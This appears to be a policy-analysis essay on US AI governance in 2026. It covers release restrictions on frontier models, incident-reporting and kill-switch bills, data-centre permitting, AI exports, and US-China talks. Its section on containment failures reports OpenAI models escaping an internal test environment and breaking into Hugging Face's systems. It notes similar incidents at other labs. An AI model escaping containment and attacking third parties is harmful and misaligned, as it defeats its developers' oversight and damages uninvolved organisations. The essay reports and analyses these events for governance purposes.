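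Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it did not want government vetting of who gets access to become the long-term norm. On the same day the government partly lifted its restrictions on Anthropic but kept Fable 5 blocked. According to PYMNTS, it did not explain why.

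Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, and on 8 July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. The restrictions lasted 19 days for Anthropic and 12 for OpenAI, both shorter than the 30-day window in the order. Neither company could choose its release date, and the industry could not know how long the next restriction would last, though an accelerationist could fairly say that neither company lost much time.

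Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) says the president now in effect sets the standards for powerful models and decides who gets early access and when the public can use them, without explicit authority from Congress. Conner also calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October article for the legal publication Lawfare.

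Conner wrote both articles, so they count as one judgment, but people with quite different politics had reached the same conclusion earlier. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post published by the Foundation for American Innovation, said on 26 June that the order had created an involuntary approval system. It complained that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a company had to do to get approval.

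The new arrangement resembles licensing more in its effect than in its procedure. A normal licence has published conditions, a decision deadline and some way to appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the arrangement "the worst version" of licensing because officials acted after release and without clear rules. It also noted that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments.

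Another possible explanation is that the administration was punishing Anthropic. The Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" in February after Anthropic refused to drop limits on military uses of its models. That dispute could help explain the order of 12 June, though the administration's allies deny that it does. It doesn't easily explain why officials also held back a model made by OpenAI, which had signed its own agreement with the department.

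The June order also probably did not cause any of this. The Commerce Department acted under separate powers, before the new testing process could have started. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that, without an orderly process, the government would improvise under pressure in a crisis, which they called "a recipe for overreach". Their warning fits what happened in June better than the accelerationists' fear of the order or Mehta and Williams's dismissal of it.

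Mehta and Williams wrongly inferred from the order's voluntary terms that the administration would show restraint. Within weeks, it had restricted the most advanced models of two leading companies. They were also wrong to expect little practical change for developers, although pressure from officials changed OpenAI's launch more than the order itself did. Their claim that technology executives can hold up or approve White House policy explains the cancelled ceremony in May but not Altman's bad news in June.

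They were right to worry about which agencies would be in charge. The Commerce Department, which has only an advisory role in the order, took the most drastic action of the summer. Their call for a national debate about regulation also looks stronger after June, because companies now had their own reason to want clear rules. The accelerationists had kept formal regulation away, but the industry got informal regulation that it couldn't predict or easily challenge.

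The agencies finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. It doesn't cover open models, which anyone can download and run, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). This is a large gap in a policy meant to give defenders a head start, because some of the most advanced open models come from Chinese companies the framework doesn't reach. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* adds that the GPT-5.6 case left unclear when the 30 days begin, whether officials can extend them, and what happens when they run out. It proposes letting a company release its model if the government misses the deadline.

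### Containment failures and incident reporting

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed five days later that its models were responsible. Anthropic, Meta and the British government's AI Security Institute reported similar incidents, according to CSIS's *AI Agent Containment Failures* (2026).

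Incidents like these expose a gap in the June order. Its review window opens when a developer is preparing to share a finished model with partners, but one of OpenAI's two models was unreleased and still in testing. A developer may ask the government about a model under development, but the order doesn't require it to do so or to report an escape. The order directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but that would be hard to apply to a developer that never intended a break-in.

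In his commentary of 24 August, Mehta argues that the Hugging Face incident reveals "deep flaws" in both the cybersecurity practices of frontier developers and the regulatory structures that oversee AI. He therefore puts some of the blame on the companies, whereas his December and June commentaries dealt mainly with the government. His argument also goes beyond his earlier concern with public trust, since Hugging Face was a third party that had agreed to nothing and would have had the same problem in a country enthusiastic about AI.

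The global observatory at UDLAP, a Mexican university, ends its short summary of Mehta's commentary with a call for enforceable containment standards, mandatory reporting of breaches during testing, and stronger evaluation requirements. The summary is weak evidence for the details of his position because it doesn't separate his proposals from the observatory's own conclusions, and it leaves out which agency would enforce the standards and how quickly a company would have to report. If the summary is accurate, Mehta now supports binding duties on developers, whereas in June he and Williams asked only that the administration "consider regulatory steps".

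Mehta moderated a panel on the subject on the day his commentary appeared. One panellist, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, made more specific proposals. According to LawAI (2026), he said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting, with powers to investigate serious cases. He also wanted the government to know more about how companies use models internally, and to prepare its response before the next major incident.

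Gaps in existing law give Arnold a good argument. Several states require AI companies to report some incidents, but in a LawAI article, he and Stephan Llerena conclude that these laws arguably did not apply to the Hugging Face breach. They add that even where the laws do apply, a company has to provide very little information. This complicates Mehta's earlier case for learning from the states, because their experiments had produced incident-reporting rules that might not cover the best-known incident so far.

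Another panellist, Helen Toner, directs CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board. In Fortune, Toner (2026) had called the incident a turning point and the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out. According to CSIS's *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures*, the panel also discussed who should be liable for crimes committed by AI agents, how to prevent abuse of a reporting system, and liability safe harbours, which protect companies that meet set conditions from some legal consequences.

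The case for making reports mandatory is that companies would otherwise keep some incidents to themselves. Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it before OpenAI said anything in public, but no outsider can do that when a model breaks rules only inside its developer's own systems. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes this point in an analysis by CNAS (2026), which says the public may be seeing only "the tip of the iceberg".

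A company that expects a lawsuit or an export ban after every report has a reason to test less thoroughly or to define an incident narrowly. The events of June made that fear more realistic by showing that the government could take a model off the market because of a warning about its safeguards. A reporting law would probably work better if it limited what officials could do with a report made in good faith but still let them investigate serious harm.

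Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the Hugging Face incident as a reason for the bill. It would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would give federal officials emergency authority to intervene, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which would require critical safety incidents to be reported, was introduced the same day.

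The bills address different parts of the problem. An off switch helps only if someone notices that a model has escaped, and a report may arrive after the damage is done. The Kill Switch Act would also give a clear legal basis to the kind of emergency power the administration improvised in June. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need temporary power to restrict a model, but wants it paired with mandatory disclosure and court review.

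The executive branch has done less in public about containment. The framework it completed in August was the last step required by an order issued before the Hugging Face incident, and it had not published the framework by mid-October. Mehta does not appear to have published a view on the finished framework or the Kill Switch Act.

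## Data centres, technology exports and diplomacy

On the day the AI Action Plan came out, Trump signed an order to speed up data-centre construction at home and another to sell American AI abroad. Mehta shares both aims. He has published only a few sentences about data centres and no detailed assessment of either order. He has said more about diplomacy, where he thinks the lack of a federal AI law weakens the American position.

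### How the permitting order works

The permitting order applies to data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, and to the things they depend on, such as power lines, gas turbines and chips. A project qualifies for federal help if its sponsor commits at least $500 million in capital spending, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, if it protects national security, or if one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. Nearly any data centre the order covers would meet the power threshold, so the $500 million threshold matters mostly for suppliers.

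The help takes several forms:

- The Commerce Department can offer loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, which are promises to buy what a project produces.
- Agencies have to look for existing exemptions from environmental review that data centres could use. If federal money covers less than half of a project's cost, they presume that the money alone does not trigger a review.
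- The Permitting Council, which coordinates federal approvals for large projects, can add data centres to its fast-track process.
- The Interior and Energy Departments have to offer suitable federal land, and the Defense Department has to look for sites on its bases that it could lease.

Developers have proposed 35 data-centre-related projects on US public land, including 17 data-centre campuses and 13 broader AI infrastructure projects, according to DCD's *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say*.

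But the order can speed up only the decisions that federal agencies make. Larkin (2026), in *Experts Discuss Importance of Data Centers to Innovation*, reports that 60 percent of the data centres scheduled for construction in the United States face delays because of supply shortages and difficulty getting reliable power and permits. Faster federal review doesn't relieve shortages of equipment such as transformers. On private land, local governments still control zoning, and residents who oppose a data centre can pressure them.

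### Local opposition

That pressure has grown quickly. Ringquist (2026), in *To Change Data Centers, Flip the Narrative on Sustainability*, writes that local opposition cancelled or stalled $292 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2026, almost half of it in the last three months of that period. The figure includes delayed projects as well as cancelled ones, so some may still be built. Ringquist also cites a survey in which three in five Americans opposed a data centre near them.

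Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year moratorium on new data centres above 50 megawatts in July 2026. A Virginia state senator proposed a three-year ban in October. The permitting order gives federal officials no power to lift restrictions like these, and the December 2025 order exempted most such rules from the preemption it sought.

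Few of Mehta's views on the subject are on record. Besides their remark about agreement between the parties, he and Williams say in their June CSIS commentary only that Americans worry about how data centres affect local communities. CSIS's July podcast episode, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, covered Hochul's order. CSIS also lists an episode and an event on 8 October about the backlash, both with the writer Jasmine Sun. The published descriptions give the topics but not Mehta's opinions.

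The midterm elections in November partly supported the claim about bipartisan agreement. DCD's *NBC exit poll* reports that 56 percent of voters said data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and 87 percent said they were a factor of some kind. However, Democrats were much more likely to say so, and the question didn't separate voters who wanted fewer data centres from those who wanted the jobs.

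Mehta gave the other side of his view at a CSIS webinar on 4 June. Larkin reports that Mehta described AI development as a winner-takes-all race and warned that Chinese models could catch up with the best American ones if the United States ran short of computing power. An accelerationist could have made the same argument. Amazon, which builds data centres on a very large scale, supported the event, according to CSIS's *Data Centers, AI, and the Future of U.S. Strategic Competitiveness* (2026), though that support doesn't make Mehta wrong.

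Computing power is also only part of the competition. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that prompted talk of a second "DeepSeek moment", a reference to the Chinese model that alarmed Washington in early 2025. The podcast discussed whether distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) had contributed to Kimi K3. If it had, more American data centres wouldn't have prevented it. Transformer argued that the panic over Chinese progress might be unwarranted.

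Mehta's two positions are compatible if communities can be persuaded to accept data centres, but he hasn't said publicly what would persuade them. His colleague Joseph Majkut, who directs the CSIS energy programme, came closer to an answer at the webinar when he said the federal government should enable states to meet the demand and not force data centres on communities. One way to do this might be to guarantee that local electricity customers won't pay for new power plants or transmission lines. Without an offer like this, the permitting order may make it easier to approve projects that local people then block.

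### How the export order works

The export order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the American AI Exports Program and invite proposals from groups of companies. Each group must offer a full-stack export package that includes servers, cloud services and applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming. The group must also name the countries it is targeting, explain who would build, own and operate the data centres, and list the federal support it wants.

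The Commerce Department then selects packages in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the White House science office. A selected package gets priority access to federal finance, which can include loans and guarantees, equity investment, insurance against political risk, and money for feasibility studies. The secretary of state chairs the group that coordinates this support. Companies must still obey American export controls, and Congress may tighten the controls on exports to China. In July, Transformer reported that the Senate's annual defence bill was set to include three bills on AI chip exports.

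The design addresses a weakness, because a government that wants AI for its hospitals may not have the staff to buy chips from one company, a model from another and security from a third. Huawei could offer much more of this in one contract, as Kratsios had complained. But by late August 2026 the Commerce Department had named no priority packages, so there is no evidence yet that federal backing wins customers who would otherwise have bought Chinese products.

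### Domestic law and influence abroad

A company that wins an export contract must still follow the buyer's laws. In the December CSIS commentary, Mehta writes that national AI laws with different requirements and scope could burden American companies in the same way as different state laws, slowing their entry into new markets. A common international approach would reduce that burden, but his main argument about diplomacy is that the United States "cannot credibly push for a unified regulatory approach globally" until it has its own vision for governing AI, backed by legislation.

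The administration prefers to sell American technology widely and make agreements with one government at a time, and it doesn't accept that it needs a unified approach. It signed technology agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea in the autumn of 2025. If a country's ministries and banks run on American chips and models, Washington gains influence there without a treaty. Separate agreements also let it avoid negotiating in bodies where, according to the AI Action Plan, Chinese companies have too much influence. Trump rejected global governance of AI again at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, and Mehta's podcast discussed this the following week.

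Europe offers some evidence for the administration's position. The European Union, which has the best-known AI law, has delayed the law's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The main foreign source of compliance costs therefore became less demanding, at least for a while, even though Congress had passed no AI law. European companies had also wanted a delay, so it is hard to say how much American pressure contributed. The law's transparency rules took effect on schedule in August.

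Mehta's "cannot" is also too strong historically. Other governments took the Biden administration seriously without an American statute. It joined the declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 and helped build an international network of AI safety institutes, using executive power and voluntary commitments from companies.

Foreign governments couldn't get a lasting promise from the United States. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order, and American priorities abroad changed with it. Mehta's argument works better as one about how long American rules last, because a foreign government that changes its rules to match American ones takes less of a risk if only Congress can change the American rules.

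Bilateral agreements have a similar problem. Washington paused its agreement with Britain in December 2025, three months after signing it, over wider trade disputes. Export finance can make an American package cheaper, but it can't exempt the package from the customer's AI law or stop the next government from cancelling an agreement. The administration also still wants other countries to adopt rules that favour innovation, and such rules are hard to promote without an example.

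American absence may help China as well. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, expects Chinese influence in international organisations to increase as the United States dismisses global governance, but adds that the organisations may matter less. If so, the administration would lose little by staying away. China still seems to think such institutions matter, since Brookings reports that it wants to build its own alternatives for governing AI. The UN's forum on AI is also continuing, with a second session due in New York in May 2027.

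Mehta has a good case that legislation would help American diplomacy, but none of this shows that an American law would persuade other countries to follow. In his commentary, he names no country that would change its rules in response, and the United States didn't copy Europe's AI law.

### The India summit

Mehta described a more modest goal around the time of the India AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. In an interview with Eastern Eye, he called for shared "baseline standards around safety, transparency and accountability" and repeated his warning about compliance costs if every country has different rules. A baseline would require less of governments than the unified approach he had discussed in December, because each country could add its own rules, but it would also remove less of the burden on companies.

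He praised the summit for including countries that AI affects deeply but that have had little part in writing the rules. He said India could "act as a bridge between advanced economies and emerging markets". Eastern Eye interviewed him on the eve of the summit and published the interview afterwards, so he was speaking before the results were known.

Mehta said most countries won't build frontier models because the most advanced ones now cost tens of billions of dollars. He advised India to apply existing technology to its own problems in areas such as farming, health and education, and cited BHASHINI, the government's translation platform, as a good example. He also wanted the Indian government to train its civil servants, hire experts, and revise its rules as it learned what worked.

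This advice suits the American export programme quite well, because countries that apply existing models need a supplier and the United States wants to be it. But the customers Mehta described also want a say in the rules. The export order offers them finance and technology, while the administration's hostility to global governance leaves them fewer forums in which to be heard.

Participation has widened while international meetings have paid less attention to safety. Laura Caroli and Mehta note this change in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report on what Congress could learn from state and foreign rules for frontier models. They write that in 2023 safety was a leading concern for many governments, and OpenAI openly called for licensing of powerful models. A baseline agreed now might therefore include more countries but require less of developers than one agreed three years earlier.

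### Talks between the United States and China

The most important agreement on AI in 2026 came from Trump's visit to Beijing in May rather than from a global forum. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there that the US and China would begin talks on AI and draw up a protocol. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* treated this as grounds for cautious optimism after a visit with few concrete results.

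Xi Jinping came to Washington for a summit in September. CSIS published *The State of AI Global Governance*, by Mehta and Christopher Collins, on the 21st, three days before the state dinner. On the 28th it published a commentary on the summit's results, credited only to "CSIS Scholars", so the commentary's conclusions can't be treated as Mehta's.

The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they also created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November.

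The White House said the leaders would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and the name reflects this unusual agreement. Researchers normally use the term for systems far more capable than people. If the governments now use it for all AI, the dialogue could be about anything from chatbots to loss of human control, so officials will first have to settle its scope.

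Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, thought the Trump-Xi summit might be remembered as a "fatal blunder" because both governments and the AI industry chose ceremony over action. Analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw AI as a shared risk but warned about competition between the two countries. Prescott's verdict seems too harsh for an agreement only days old. A channel for incidents could be useful even between rivals who agree on nothing else, because it lets one government tell the other that an attack was an accident. There is still reason for doubt, because talks under Biden produced only one meeting on AI risk, in Geneva in May 2024.

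The summit is some evidence against Mehta's argument about credibility, because China agreed to the channel and the dialogue while the United States still had no federal AI law. Chinese leaders presumably cared more about American power and models than about what Congress had passed.

Domestic law may matter more once the talks start. American officials can't warn Beijing that an AI agent has broken into Chinese systems unless they know about the break-in, and no federal law requires a developer to report a containment failure. Voluntary reports might arrive in time, but it would be unwise for a channel between governments to depend on them.

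The United States also has to decide who represents it in talks with China. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know most about testing models often lack political authority and those with authority can't evaluate the models. It names nine American agencies and offices that could contribute, including CAISI, the NSA and the Treasury, but none is in charge of both testing models and negotiating with China.

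Trump may have been trying to fix this when he planned to appoint an "AI czar" in September and launched a "Super Intelligence Force" in October. Mehta discussed both in broadcasts. A president can name a coordinator quickly, but it would probably take an act of Congress to give that person the power to demand information from developers and to keep the arrangement in place under the next president.
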